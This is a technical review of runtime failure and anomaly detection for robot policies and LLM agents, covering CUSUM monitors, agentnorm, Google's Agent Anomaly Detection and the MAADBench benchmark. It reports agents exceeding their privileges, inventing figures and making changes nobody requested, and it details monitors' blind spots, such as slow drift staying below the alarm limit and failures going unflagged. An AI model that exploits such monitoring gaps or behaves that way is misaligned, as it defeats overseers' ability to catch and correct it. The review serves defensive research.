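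The new score, logpZO, uses flow matching, a method that trains a network f to turn data into random noise Z. Training mixes an observation with noise in a proportion u between 0 and 1 and minimises the squared error in

f(O + u(Z − O), u) ≈ Z − O

The score for a new observation is ‖O + f(O, 0)‖². Xu and colleagues explain that a familiar observation should turn into typical noise, and an unfamiliar one into something improbable. More simply, the one-step formula measures how badly the network reproduces its input with the sign reversed. At u = 0, the network receives only the observation and has no information about Z, whose average is zero, so its best prediction is −O, which gives a score of zero. In this form, logpZO is closely related to an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

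### An alarm limit that changes during the run

Some moments in a normal run are harder than others. A robot's score may always rise while it grasps an object, so one fixed threshold would be too strict during the grasp or too loose afterwards. FAIL-Detect instead uses a limit for each time step,

upperₜ = μₜ + h · wₜ

FAIL-Detect divides a set of successful runs into two parts. From the first part, it computes the average score μₜ and a width wₜ at each step. The width can be larger where normal scores vary more. For each run in the second part, it finds the largest deviation from μₜ, measured in units of wₜ. The number h is the 95% quantile of these deviations.

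Suppose h is 1.5. If normal scores average 20 with a width of 4 during a grasp, the limit is 26. If they average 5 with a width of 1 while the arm moves, the limit is 6.5. A score of 10 is then normal during the grasp but raises an alarm during the movement.

The conformal method sets h using only the largest deviation from each run, so the 5% false-alarm rate applies to whole runs. This avoids OAT's problem of treating dependent steps as separate examples. But the method needs at least 19 runs to guarantee a rate of at most 5%, and in five of the eight real-robot settings the second part had only 12 to 18. With 12 runs, even setting h to the highest deviation guarantees only a rate of at most about 8%.

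### Accuracy and detection times

The four simulated tasks were placing a nut on a peg, passing a hammer between two arms, moving a can and assembling a hanging frame. Xu and colleagues raised a camera by 10 cm partway through the run to create an unfamiliar setting. The tasks on a real two-armed robot were folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The changes to these tasks included pulling the towel away after the first fold, starting with it crumpled beside an unfamiliar spatula, and replacing the usual cleaning towel with a green one.

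Balanced accuracy for the best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. For example, a detector that caught 57% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of successes would have a balanced accuracy of 76%. The reported averages are optimistic because picking the best score for each setting requires labelled failures. Xu and colleagues also chose the inputs for some scores by how well those inputs performed, so the published design depends partly on failure labels, even though the detectors train only on successes.

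logpZO was the most consistent score, ranking among the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons and 9 of 12 real ones. It took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 for STAC, which has to generate 256 possible plans each time.

Alarms came much earlier with the time-varying threshold. On the nut task, successful runs lasted 151 steps on average. STAC with its original fixed threshold took an average of 352 steps to detect failures, which was too late to be useful. With the time-varying threshold, it took an average of 119. In most cases, logpZO also raised its alarms well before a successful run would normally end.

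### When something is new but not wrong

An unfamiliar run can still succeed. After the camera moved, the simulated robot completed 84% of the can tasks, down from 98%. When limits were based on familiar settings, most detectors on the real robot flagged many, and sometimes nearly all, of the successful runs that began in unfamiliar settings. Recalibrating on successful runs from each new setting helped, but an operator would have to collect those runs first. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the successful runs were so slow or jerky that they should perhaps count as failures. That may be reasonable for a surgical robot, but it changes what the detector is supposed to find.

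Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, present FIPER, which raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy is also uncertain about what to do. It measures unfamiliarity with RND. To measure uncertainty, it generates many possible actions and calculates their entropy, which is low when the actions fall into a few clear groups.

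Variance would be misleading here because it can be higher for a robot with two good routes than for a confused one. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and half its generated actions point to −1 and half to +1. The variance is 1. If the robot is confused and its actions are spread evenly between −1 and +1, the variance is only about 0.33. Entropy is higher for the confused robot, as it should be. With eight equal bins, it is 3 bits for the confused robot and 1 bit for the robot with two clear routes.

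FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 0.78 over five tasks, compared with 0.69 for logpZO. It caught 91% of failures but flagged 35% of successful runs. Requiring only one of its two signals would have caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes. With a stricter threshold, FIPER caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successes. Römer and colleagues trained on successes, but they chose each method's time window and threshold type by its performance on the test tasks, which again required labelled outcomes.

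### Keeping a planner within familiar territory

A novelty score can also guide a robot before it acts. Some planners use a world model to predict the results of many action sequences and choose the sequence with the best predicted result. If the model is wrong outside its training data, the planner may choose a sequence that is predicted to work but fails in practice.

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, trained a variational autoencoder on the same images as the world model and added its reconstruction error to the planner's cost:

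L = L_goal + w Σᵢ rᵢ

L_goal is the distance between the final imagined state and the goal, rᵢ is the reconstruction error of imagined state i, and w sets how strongly the planner avoids unfamiliar states. In simulations, the final distance from the goal fell by 7% when pushing small particles, 27% with a rope and 42% with a cloth.

Each result averages only five scenes and uses the best of four penalty weights for that environment. A weight of 0.125 was best for the rope but made results on the particle task worse than using no penalty. The penalty also discourages the robot from trying anything new, including actions that would work. This is less harmful than a false alarm when a familiar route exists, but it could prevent the robot from solving a task that requires an unfamiliar one.

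### What carries over to language agents

The closest equivalent of a dynamics model for a language agent would predict the result of a tool call from the call itself. For example, a request for a customer's record should return that customer's record in the usual format. A large prediction error would suggest that the tool had changed or the data was corrupted. The agent's choice of tool would not directly affect this error. The method would work best for structured results, because web search results are much less predictable. Even then, a false record in the correct format could still produce a small error.

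Predicting the agent's next message is harder. The robot results suggest estimating how probable the observed step is instead of measuring its distance from one average prediction. But the same request can be worded in hundreds of ways, each with a low probability, so a detector would have to group wordings by meaning, much as FIPER groups robot actions by position. Generating many alternatives at every step would also take a lot of computation if each requires a call to a large model.

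Ensemble disagreement would help only if the models were trained on enough normal runs to agree on familiar steps. With a few dozen runs, as in the MASC experiments, they might disagree on almost every step. Even if they agreed, the step could still be wrong, because models trained on the same data can learn the same mistake.

FAIL-Detect's practice of calibrating on whole successful runs is easy to apply to language-model agents. Its time-varying limit is harder to apply because step 5 may be a database search in one run and the final answer in another. A builder could instead set separate limits for planning, searching and answering.

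## Alarms on live agents, and agents that change

FAIL-Detect compares each step's score with a limit, so a run in which many steps are slightly odd can end without an alarm. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) alarm adds up small deviations and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for continuous inspection. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) uses it to monitor language-model agents while they work.

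The monitor gives each step a surprise zₜ, which measures how badly a model predicted that step, and updates a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), starting from S₀ = 0

The alarm goes off when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. The constant k is the amount of surprise that the monitor tolerates at each step. With k = 0.5 and h = 1.8, four moderately surprising steps are enough:

| Step | Surprise zₜ | Total Sₜ | Alarm |
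|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | no |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | no |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.3 | no |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | yes |

A limit of 1.8 on single steps would have missed this run, because its largest surprise is 1.2. If the second and fourth surprises had been 0.2, the total would never have risen above 0.4.

The total can't fall below zero, so a long normal stretch can't offset later surprises. Without that floor, twenty steps with a surprise of 0.2 would bring the total to −6, and the four steps in the table would then raise it only to −4.

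The alarm also takes time to detect a failure. If surprises average 1.0 once a failure begins, the total grows by 0.5 per step and passes 1.8 after four steps. Doubling h to 3.6 would reduce false alarms but delay detection of the same failure to eight steps. *SNAGLINE*, an open-source agent monitor, applies a cumulative sum to tool response times, with defaults of k = 0.5 and h = 5.

### Three channels of surprise

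Dubey's basic version describes each step with 43 numbers, in three channels:

- Text: 32 numbers computed from the three-character fragments in the step's output.
- Uncertainty: 4 numbers based on the probabilities that the language model gave to its own tokens.
- Action: 7 numbers covering the type of action, the time it took, the length of the output and any error.

The text channel is fast because it needs no embedding model, but it can assign quite different vectors to two sentences that mean the same thing in different words.

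In each channel, an echo state network predicts the next step. This is a recurrent network whose internal weights are random and never change. Training fits only its last, linear layer, and uses only healthy runs. That takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 for a GRU. The surprise comes from the worst-predicted number in the channel:

qₜ = max over d of ((x̂ₜ,d − xₜ,d) / σ_d)²

Here σ_d is the typical prediction error for number d in healthy runs. Dubey averages qₜ over several random networks and rescales it to get zₜ. Each channel has its own running total, and the alarm is based on the highest of the three. A single average over all 43 numbers would dilute a change that affects only the four uncertainty numbers. In simulation, this arrangement mattered more than the choice of network, since a GRU with the same totals outperformed the echo state network.

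Dubey sets h at a high quantile of the highest total from each healthy validation run, so the false-alarm rate applies to whole runs, as in FAIL-Detect. Unlike the thresholds in LumiMAS and Trajectory Guard, h can be set without labelled failures.

### Simulated and live results

Dubey collected 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, from agents built on three small open-weight models and on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper has conflicting figures for how many of these runs used real tools, with 770 in one place and all of them in another. Dubey planted most of the failures, so the step where each of those begins is known.

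The study's best-known figures come from a simulator that generates the numbers for each step directly, without a language model, and not from these agents. In the simulator, the monitor detected 71% of failures with false alarms on 4.4% of healthy runs, an AUROC of 0.872 and an average lead of 4.6 steps. Dubey says this clearly in the full paper and bases no claim about deployment on these results. However, a shorter abstract of *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, attributes the 71% detection rate and the AUROC of 0.872 to the 2,823 runs.

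On nine collections of live runs, the share of planted failures that the monitor detected varied widely:

| Failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48% to 100% |
| Cascade of tool errors | 17% to 100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66% to 86% on four of five collections |
| Malformed data from a tool | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0% to 20% |

Failures that change what the agent does are much easier to detect than bad data that leaves its behaviour unchanged. Dubey later added nine numbers that describe the content of tool results, such as whether a result is relevant to the query. This raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58% across ten datasets, and detection of behavioural failures from 74% to 79%.

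In the live examples that Dubey plots, the alarm sounds one step after the failure begins. The cumulative sum can't have contributed much in those cases, because one very large surprise was enough to trigger the alarm. Gradual failures would be a better test of the sum, but the monitor misses slow changes of goal. This is probably because each prediction starts from the latest step, which already includes any earlier drift. If each new step is only slightly further off course, its surprise stays below k and the total never grows.

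### Against a detector without memory

Dubey compared the cumulative-sum monitor with a Mahalanobis detector that keeps no running total and takes about a fiftieth of the computation. The monitor caught 64% of 1,002 planted failures, and the Mahalanobis detector caught 43%. The gap widened the longer the run continued after the failure began. It was 9 percentage points when at most three steps remained, 14 with four to eight, and 40 with nine or more.

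The cumulative-sum monitor and Mahalanobis distance had almost the same average AUROC over the datasets, at 0.802 and 0.807. On one collection of short runs, Mahalanobis distance did better, with 0.848 against 0.777. A combination of the two reached 0.826, but Dubey fitted its weights to labelled failures. On seven of the eight datasets, the combination did not beat the better of the two detectors. Dubey cites isolation forests as a related baseline but reports no results for one.

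Many real failures end a run before much evidence can build up. In AFTraj-2K, another team's collection of agent runs, 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of the error. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 on this collection, but with false alarms capped at 5%, it caught only 4.8% of the failures, no more than random alarms would. It did better on ATBench, a safety benchmark, catching 31% of unsafe runs. It caught 51% of the runs where agents used more privileges than they should, but only 4% of those involving inaccurate information.

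Dubey describes these two results as transfer without retraining. That is hard to reconcile with another test in the paper, where a monitor fitted to runs by Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of only 0.527 on the same tasks run by Llama 3.1 8B. Perhaps Dubey kept the monitor's design but refitted it to healthy runs from the outside collections.

### Mistakes that nobody planted

Dubey also ran 30 tasks with no planted failures and at a high temperature, which makes the model's output more random. Eleven runs failed. The agent stopped silently in seven, invented a figure in three and misused retrieved material in one. The monitor caught one of the three invented figures, and its AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.42, worse than guessing. Refitting the monitor to healthy runs at the same temperature did not help, because it then flagged 36% of healthy runs. A five-line check for whether the last step was empty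 or an unfinished tool call caught all seven silent stops.

The monitor did better on tasks where the agent had to gather figures and report a total, and most mistakes were in arithmetic. At the ordinary temperature, it caught 54% of the failures but also flagged 11 of 63 correct runs, or 17%. If 5% of runs failed in deployment, only about one alarm in seven would be for a run that had failed.

Simple checks were far more precise on the same runs. One recomputed the total from the tool results the agent had received, and another confirmed that the agent had made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures and flagged none of the 63 correct runs. Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting those failures, so a later set of 120 runs is the fairer test. On that set, the checks caught 93% of failures and again raised no false alarms. They need no model of normal behaviour,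 but someone has to specify the required calls, and many tasks have no total to recompute.

### Escalating to a judge

A monitor that needs little compute can also decide which steps to escalate to a language-model judge. Dubey first simulated this with a judge assumed to catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of normal cases. Escalation recovered 82% of the detections that judging every step would have made, with 8% of the calls. When Dubey measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of normal cases. With those rates in the simulation, escalation recovered 43%. A stronger current model might come closer to the rates Dubey first assumed.

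The judge and the monitor also caught different failures. The judge caught all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of cases with corrupted context, while the monitor caught every corrupted case in the same collection. If the judge has to confirm each alarm, it will dismiss most of the corrupted cases the monitor found. Letting either one raise an alarm would avoid this, but would combine their false alarms and require more calls to the judge.

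### Whether repair helped

Repair raised the share of successful tasks from 52% to 73%, but the simple checks triggered the repairs, not the learned monitor. Dubey took 55 runs with wrong answers, returned each to the last step where the agent gathered facts, and let the agent continue with one of several hints.

| Second attempt | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| No hint | 16% |
| Told to use the calculator | 28% |
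| Told to check its work again | 36% |
| Told which check failed, with the figures | 36% |
| Told which check failed, without figures | 45% |

Some of the gain comes from trying again, so results with hints should be compared with the 16% achieved without one. Only the 45% result is clearly higher after correcting for the number of hints tested. Nearly half of the hints with figures contained the correct total, but they worked no better than a general instruction to check again. Being told where to look apparently helped the agent more than being given the answer. MASC's correction agent, by contrast, receives only a signal that a step looks unusual.

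In a separate test of 25 live runs, the monitor's own alarms triggered repairs. A second attempt fixed four of five changes of goal, but it could not fix a broken tool, because the tool returned the same bad result. For runs stuck in a loop, the benefit was that they ended after 10 steps instead of 30.

### When the application changes

A monitor compares each run with past runs, so an update to the agent can look like a failure. Solomon and colleagues tested two updates to the trip planner that LumiMAS monitors. When they reworded one agent's description without changing its meaning, the false positive rate rose only from 25% to 27%. When they gave the agents a weather tool that was absent from the training runs, it rose to 89%. Recall also rose to 100%, but only because the detector flagged nearly every run.

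The paper's discussion refers to tool replacement, but the appendix test only added a tool. Replacing a tool would probably also require retraining, though the experiment doesn't show how much it would raise false alarms. Testing one reworded description also doesn't establish that every change of wording is safe. For example, an instruction to give shorter answers would change the length and token counts that LumiMAS measures.

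Retraining takes about five minutes on a GPU or 68 minutes on a CPU. Collecting benign runs of the updated application takes longer. The original detectors used about 2,000 such runs per application, and Solomon and colleagues do not test how few would be enough after an update.

Even a sampling setting or a slower server can change what counts as normal. Dubey concludes that the healthy runs used for fitting must come from the exact configuration in use, including its temperature, tools and typical delays. In the test that moved the monitor from Qwen to Llama, 75% of healthy runs triggered an alarm. Refitting on Llama's own healthy runs raised the AUROC from 0.527 to 0.885.

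### An agent the monitor has never seen

*agentnorm* is an open-source Python package designed to monitor agents that change often. It has five detectors and reports their results separately. According to its documentation, when detectors fitted to one group of agents received benign runs from a real agent outside that group, at least one detector raised an alert on every run.

| Detector | What it checks | Alerts on benign runs | After the fix |
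|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | amount of data returned | 0% | 0% |
| Sequence | order of tool calls | 0% | 0% |
| Scope | whose data the agent accessed | 0% | 0% |
| Novel tool | tools the agent had not used before | 100% | 0% |
| Rate | number of calls in a run | 53.6% | switched off |

Every tool was new for this agent, so the novel-tool detector flagged every run. The fix depends on what each detector measures. For quantities that are comparable across agents, such as data volume, agentnorm uses data from other agents until the new agent has enough history. The scope detector needs no history, because access to another customer's data depends on permission. The number of calls per run varies too much between agents to use other agents' data, so agentnorm switches off the detector that measures it for a new agent and reports that the detector is not yet calibrated. It also starts a new baseline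 for each version of an agent.

The fix can make agentnorm miss repeated calls by a new agent version. In a test on synthetic runs, agentnorm caught every case in which a familiar agent made the same call ten times in a row, but none in 1,000 runs when the agent version was new. According to the documentation, the fix did not reduce detection of five kinds of generated attack, but those attacks were easy to detect. The evidence from real traffic comes from one deployment and only tens of runs.

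Frequent updates make calibration difficult too. If five detectors share a false-alarm budget of 1%, each gets 0.2%, and estimating a threshold for that rate takes at least 500 runs. An agent that runs 50 times a day and changes every week would produce only 350 runs per version. When there are too few runs, agentnorm uses the highest observed score as the threshold and warns that false alarms will exceed the budget.

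### Noticing that a baseline is out of date

An agent can change without notice, for example when a provider alters a hosted model but keeps its name. agentnorm can test for this by sending the model a fixed set of prompts and comparing the style of the new answers with that of earlier ones. With 10 prompts, the test distinguished Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 from Amazon's Nova Lite 47% of the time, and with 50 prompts it always did. It rarely detected a change in the retrieved documents when the model stayed the same.

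An operator can also watch the share of runs that raise an alarm, but each check is another chance to signal a change that hasn't happened. If the true share stays at 1%, a standard test with a nominal 5% error rate, repeated after each of 10,000 runs, has about a 35% chance of signalling a change at some point. agentnorm offers a test designed for continuous checking, which reduced this chance to about 3%, but it is slow to detect small changes. When the share doubled to 2% after 100 runs, the test typically took another 879 runs to detect it. A change as large as the one from LumiMAS's new tool would be obvious much sooner.

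*SNAGLINE* lets operators refit its baseline on a schedule, using the most recent runs. This keeps up with gradual change, but if the agent has been failing unnoticed in those runs, the monitor will learn the failure as normal. Checking the runs' outcomes before each refit would reduce that risk.

### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Commercial products combine learned detection with other methods. Google offers Agent Anomaly Detection in private preview to customers who run agents on its cloud platform, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* in September. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, statistical and small machine-learning models first look for outliers in the agents' logs. A second layer uses a model to assess the flagged sessions and explain the verdict in plain language, and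 a third examines individual tool calls.

Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that lists a company's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit policy, but the pattern is unusual, so a statistical model can flag the session. The language model can then assess whether the user had a legitimate reason to copy the catalogue.

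The overview does not specify whether the first layer learns a separate baseline for each agent, and it gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The built-in detectors cover known threats, such as tool misuse, privilege abuse and endless loops, so the system does not rely only on detecting departures from normal behaviour. Google is also developing a way for customers to write their own detectors and fixed rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* describes a companion service that looks for specific signs of attack, such as connections to known malicious addresses.

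Analysing only flagged sessions saves money, but if the first layer misses a failure because it looks statistically ordinary, the language model never analyses it. The analysis also runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but a harmful action may be complete before anyone receives a warning.

Google has a different product, also in preview, for blocking actions. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a judge model that checks tool calls against a customer's rules before they run. The customer must write down what is forbidden, but the product needs no history of normal runs, so it can work on an agent's first day.

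### Companies still defining normal activity

Many companies have not yet established a baseline of normal activity for their AI agents. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of security professionals by Abnormal AI, which sells security software based on behavioural analysis. Roughly half of the respondents said their organisations had baselines for agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. Nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five rated them very or extremely effective.

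The vendor has a commercial interest in showing demand for such monitoring, and the answers are self-assessments, not measured detection rates. Respondents who called their organisations highly effective may never have tested their baselines on a new version of an agent.

Short-lived agents make the problem harder. One security chief in the survey described AI activity that lasted only 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may see the network traffic but not know which agent produced it, particularly if another process created the agent for a single job. A baseline for each agent is little use when an agent runs only once, so the monitor would have to group agents by task or by the permissions they use.

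## MAADBench, which tests 25 detectors on the same runs

Researchers have tested most agent monitors on data they collected themselves, using their own definitions of failure, so the published scores are hard to compare. *MAADBench*, released in September 2026, compares 25 detectors on the same multi-agent runs and labels every action automatically. The 25 include eight versions of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 (four sizes, each with two kinds of prompt) and two versions of G-Safeguard, so there are 17 distinct methods. They include BlindGuard but not LumiMAS, MASC, XG-Guard or OAT.

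### Escape rooms with known answers

Each task is an escape room described in text. In one easy room, a note contains two short Python programs. The agents have to run the first and pass its result, 3, to the second, which returns 16. The rules add 1,000,000 to this, making 1,000,016. A hint gives the unit, kelvin, and points to a thermometer that reads 88 °C. Adding 1,000,016 kelvin to that temperature gives the correct final reading, 1,000,104 °C. The agents should ignore a second note, whose program has a syntax error, and a second thermometer, which reads −218 °C although the room is comfortable.

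Software builds each room from parts whose answers it already knows, so it can check every action. The agents choose a note, solve it, find the instrument, convert units, update the reading and confirm that the puzzle is solved. Harder rooms have two or three puzzles. The hardest have four, and solving one can lock or unlock others, so a planning agent has to choose an order that doesn't leave the agents stuck. There are up to about 10³⁷ possible tasks, so a language model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, and researchers can generate new runs whenever new models appear.

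The team generated 200 rooms and had agents attempt them with and without a unit-conversion tool. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-R1. The team tested every model except Opus at three temperatures. The 5,200 runs cost $394 in total. Opus solved 48% of its rooms and GPT-4.1 solved 17%. The team compared detectors on 17,180 actions from runs at temperature zero, and 19.68% of these actions were wrong.

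### Results by level of supervision

The detectors differed in the information they received. Isolation forest trained on all actions without labels. Zero-shot Gemma received a description of the agents and possible errors, but no examples. One-class methods trained only on correct actions. Semi-supervised methods also received labels for 5% of the wrong actions (roughly 130), and supervised methods received every label.

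The table gives AUROC over all test actions, then the average AUROC when each of the seven action types is scored separately. Deep SAD is a version of Deep SVDD that also pushes known anomalies away from the centre. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before.

| Detector | Supervision | All actions | Within one type of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | none | 0.543 | 0.53 |
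| Gemma 4 E4B | zero-shot | 0.596 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 4 31B | zero-shot | 0.594 | 0.64 |
| BlindGuard | one-class | 0.415 | 0.47 |
| TAM | one-class | 0.423 | 0.44 |
| Autoencoder | one-class | 0.511 | 0.59 |
| Deep SVDD | one-class | 0.592 | 0.53 |
| One-class support vector machine | one-class | 0.600 | 0.61 |
| DOMINANT | one-class | 0.702 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 31B | six examples | 0.628 | 0.71 |
| G-Safeguard | 5% of errors | 0.797 | 0.67 |
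| Deep SAD | 5% of errors | 0.803 | 0.69 |
| G-Safeguard | full | 0.834 | 0.71 |
| XGBoost | full | 0.878 | 0.78 |

The four zero-shot Gemma models scored between 0.54 and 0.60, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. The one-class methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.70. BlindGuard and the graph method TAM both did worse than guessing. Both rely on normal agents resembling their neighbours, but in an escape room each agent has its own job. Deep SVDD's score of 0.592 is unreliable because its standard deviation across data splits was 0.10.

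DOMINANT, the graph autoencoder, scores highest among the one-class methods, but its alarms would be of little use. MAADBench set every detector to flag as many actions as there were errors in the test set, a number an operator would not know. Even so, only 27% of DOMINANT's alarms were correct, compared with 18% for random alarms and 59% for XGBoost.

### Recognising the action instead of the error

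The agents got 43% of their updates to a reading wrong but only 0.5% of their final checks, so a detector can get a good overall AUROC by giving every update a high score, whether or not the update is correct. If the five actions that every puzzle requires were equally common, ranking actions only by the error rate of their type would give an AUROC of about 0.82. Only three of the 25 detectors, all supervised, beat that.

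DOMINANT seems to have benefited from this. Its average AUROC within a single type of action was 0.45, so it did not tell right actions from wrong ones of the same kind. The largest Gemma model showed the opposite pattern. Its zero-shot average within types was 0.64, higher than that of any one-class method. On the mathematics and coding problems it scored 0.77, the highest of all 25 detectors, even though it had to answer "yes" or "no" without working through the problem.

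XGBoost averaged 0.78 within types, so it did learn to recognise errors. However, the team randomly assigned 80% of individual actions to the training set and the rest to the test set, without keeping runs together. About 96% of test actions from the middle of a run therefore have at least one direct neighbour in the training set. Neighbouring actions have similar inputs, because XGBoost's input includes an embedding of everything the agents wrote up to that action, and an error in one action often causes an error in the next. XGBoost may therefore be partly recognising runs whose errors were in its training data. Assigning whole rooms to one set or the other would prevent this.

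### How large the supervision gap is

*MAADBench* reports a gap of about 0.28 between the best supervised detector, XGBoost (0.878), and the best unsupervised one, the best zero-shot Gemma (0.596). It compares this with a gap of about 0.20 on ordinary tabular data, based on *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), which tested 30 algorithms on 57 data sets.

The gap depends on which detector is chosen to represent the unsupervised methods. Those in *ADBench* all trained on unlabelled data, so their closest counterpart here is isolation forest, which gives a gap of 0.34. With DOMINANT the gap is 0.18, slightly smaller than on tabular data. Within single types of action, XGBoost is only 0.14 ahead of the largest zero-shot Gemma. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that agent errors are harder to find without labels than other anomalies.

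If these anomalies are harder to detect, one reason may be that they are so common. Unsupervised methods rely on anomalies being rare, and in MAADBench nearly one action in five is wrong. When Han and colleagues repeated the anomalies in their data up to six times, the AUROC of unsupervised methods fell by a median of 16%, while that of methods that used labels hardly changed. The frequency of anomalies can't explain the poor results of one-class methods, which trained only on correct actions. Those methods more likely did poorly because a wrong number in a well-formed answer barely changes the embedding, the token count or the time taken.

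A few labels helped a lot in both studies. In *ADBench*, most semi-supervised methods beat the best unsupervised one once they had labels for 1% of the anomalies. In the escape rooms, Deep SAD scored 0.80 with roughly 130 labelled errors, while Deep SVDD, its unsupervised counterpart, scored 0.59. But GGAD, a graph method, scored only 0.52 with the same labels.

### Which errors escape

Planning errors had the lowest average AUROC, 0.51, though detectors ranged from 0.14 for TAM to 0.87 for XGBoost. In the hardest rooms, choosing the wrong puzzle can look harmless at the time and make the room unsolvable three moves later. The zero-shot Gemma models scored between 0.19 and 0.36, which means they tended to give bad choices lower anomaly scores than good ones.

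XGBoost's high score may come from recognising which model was writing rather than from detecting flaws in the plan. DeepSeek-R1 made no planning errors and the Claude models made few, while GPT-4.1 chose wrongly 29% of the time and GPT-5.4 34%. If each model had made equally many choices, a detector that only recognised the model would have an AUROC of about 0.81 on planning errors.

The detectors also often missed the first error in a chain. In puzzles with several errors, they caught on average 29% of the first errors, 47% of those in the middle and 29% of the last. *MAADBench* concludes that root causes remain hard to detect. But the detectors were at most four percentage points worse on first errors than on the same types of action in general, so being first in a chain makes little difference by itself, and the type of action probably matters more. DOMINANT caught 53% of first errors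 but only 2% of last errors, which are often wrong updates, while XGBoost caught 38% of first errors and 67% of last errors.

Errors that make a puzzle fail can look ordinary. For example, an agent might misconvert a unit and submit a thermometer reading that is wrong but has the right format. Unsupervised and one-class detectors were often worse at catching such errors than errors that didn't make the puzzle fail. Supervised detectors did better on them, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.88. *MAADBench* calls these errors "loud" because the puzzle fails, but many of them would usually be called silent failures because they produce no error message.

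### Differences between the underlying models

Detectors generally did best on runs by DeepSeek-R1 and worst on runs by the GPT models. The AUROC of the largest Gemma model, given six examples, varied by nearly 0.38 depending on which model produced the runs. The AUROCs of detectors trained with labels varied much less.

One likely reason is that models make different mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 picked the wrong note 54% of the time, while each of the other four did so less than 4% of the time. A more capable model can still make more errors of some kinds. GPT-5.4 got more actions right overall than DeepSeek-R1 (82% against 68%) but was much worse at planning.

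All five models contributed to the training set, so these results don't show how well a detector would work on runs from a model that wasn't in its training data. The benchmark's generator would make this easy to test, by training a detector on runs from four models and testing it on runs from the fifth.

### Why an earlier study reported 96% accuracy

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had far better results with a one-class detector in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*. They collected runs from a stock-market assistant with three agents and a research-writing assistant with nine. They report 4,275 and 894 runs respectively, but the first figure is probably a misprint for 4,725, which is both the sum of the normal and anomalous runs they list and the product of their 525 queries, three system prompts and three language models.

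MAADBench describes each run with 16 features, including token counts, delays, prompt lengths, the total number of steps and the number of distinct steps. The table gives the accuracy of four methods. SVDD is the sphere-fitting method of Tax and Duin.

| Method | Training | Stock market | Research writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | supervised | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| SVDD | one-class | 96.5% | 89.6% |
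| Isolation forest | one-class | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| K-means clustering | unsupervised | 85.3% | 83.0% |

Most of the runs were anomalous, so a monitor that flagged everything would have been right 62% and 64% of the time. SVDD still scored well above both figures.

The scores are high mainly because of how Pathak and colleagues defined an anomaly. They labelled a run anomalous if it called any agent or tool more than once, recorded an error or left the path an expert had laid down for that query. Repeated calls alone account for about half of the anomalous runs. Two of the features, the number of steps and the number of different steps, nearly reveal the label, because a run with more steps than different steps must have repeated something. Path features were also the most important for both XGBoost and SVDD. The anomalies that both methods missed tended to be short runs that took a wrong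 path without repetition or error.

The random split may also have helped, because each stock-market query produced nine runs, and a query with runs in the training set probably had runs in the test set too. Pathak and colleagues also tuned each method's settings on a validation set drawn from the labelled runs, so the one-class results may depend on labelled failures.

Pathak and colleagues' labels don't cover the errors that matter most in the escape rooms. They list missing details in the final answer as a kind of silent failure, but leave this out of their labelling rules. A run that follows the expected path and gives a wrong answer therefore counts as normal. The high scores are for detecting an unusual path, so the two studies measure different things.

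### How far an escape room resembles real work

In the escape rooms, the software decides which agent acts next and what kind of action it takes, and the agents fill in the content in a fixed format. Real agents often choose their own next step, so they can repeat a search twenty times, edit the wrong file or stop too early. Detectors of unusual behaviour might do better on such failures because there is more behaviour to observe.

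Evidence from real use suggests that these failures are common. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied about 42,800 runs by coding agents at Meta and found misbehaviour in 29% of them. Agents failed to follow instructions in 16% of runs, repeatedly mishandled tools in 14%, made changes nobody had requested in 7% and got stuck in loops in 5%. These figures come from language-model classifiers, so they are estimates. A monitor can detect repeated tool failures and loops from a record of behaviour alone, but it has to compare the run with the request to recognise an ignored instruction.

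Like the failures in the escape rooms, though, real coding failures can stay hidden for a long time. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had people check 1,184 failed runs by agents working at a command line. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and were past recovery by about step 12, but half showed no visible sign of failure until about step 16.

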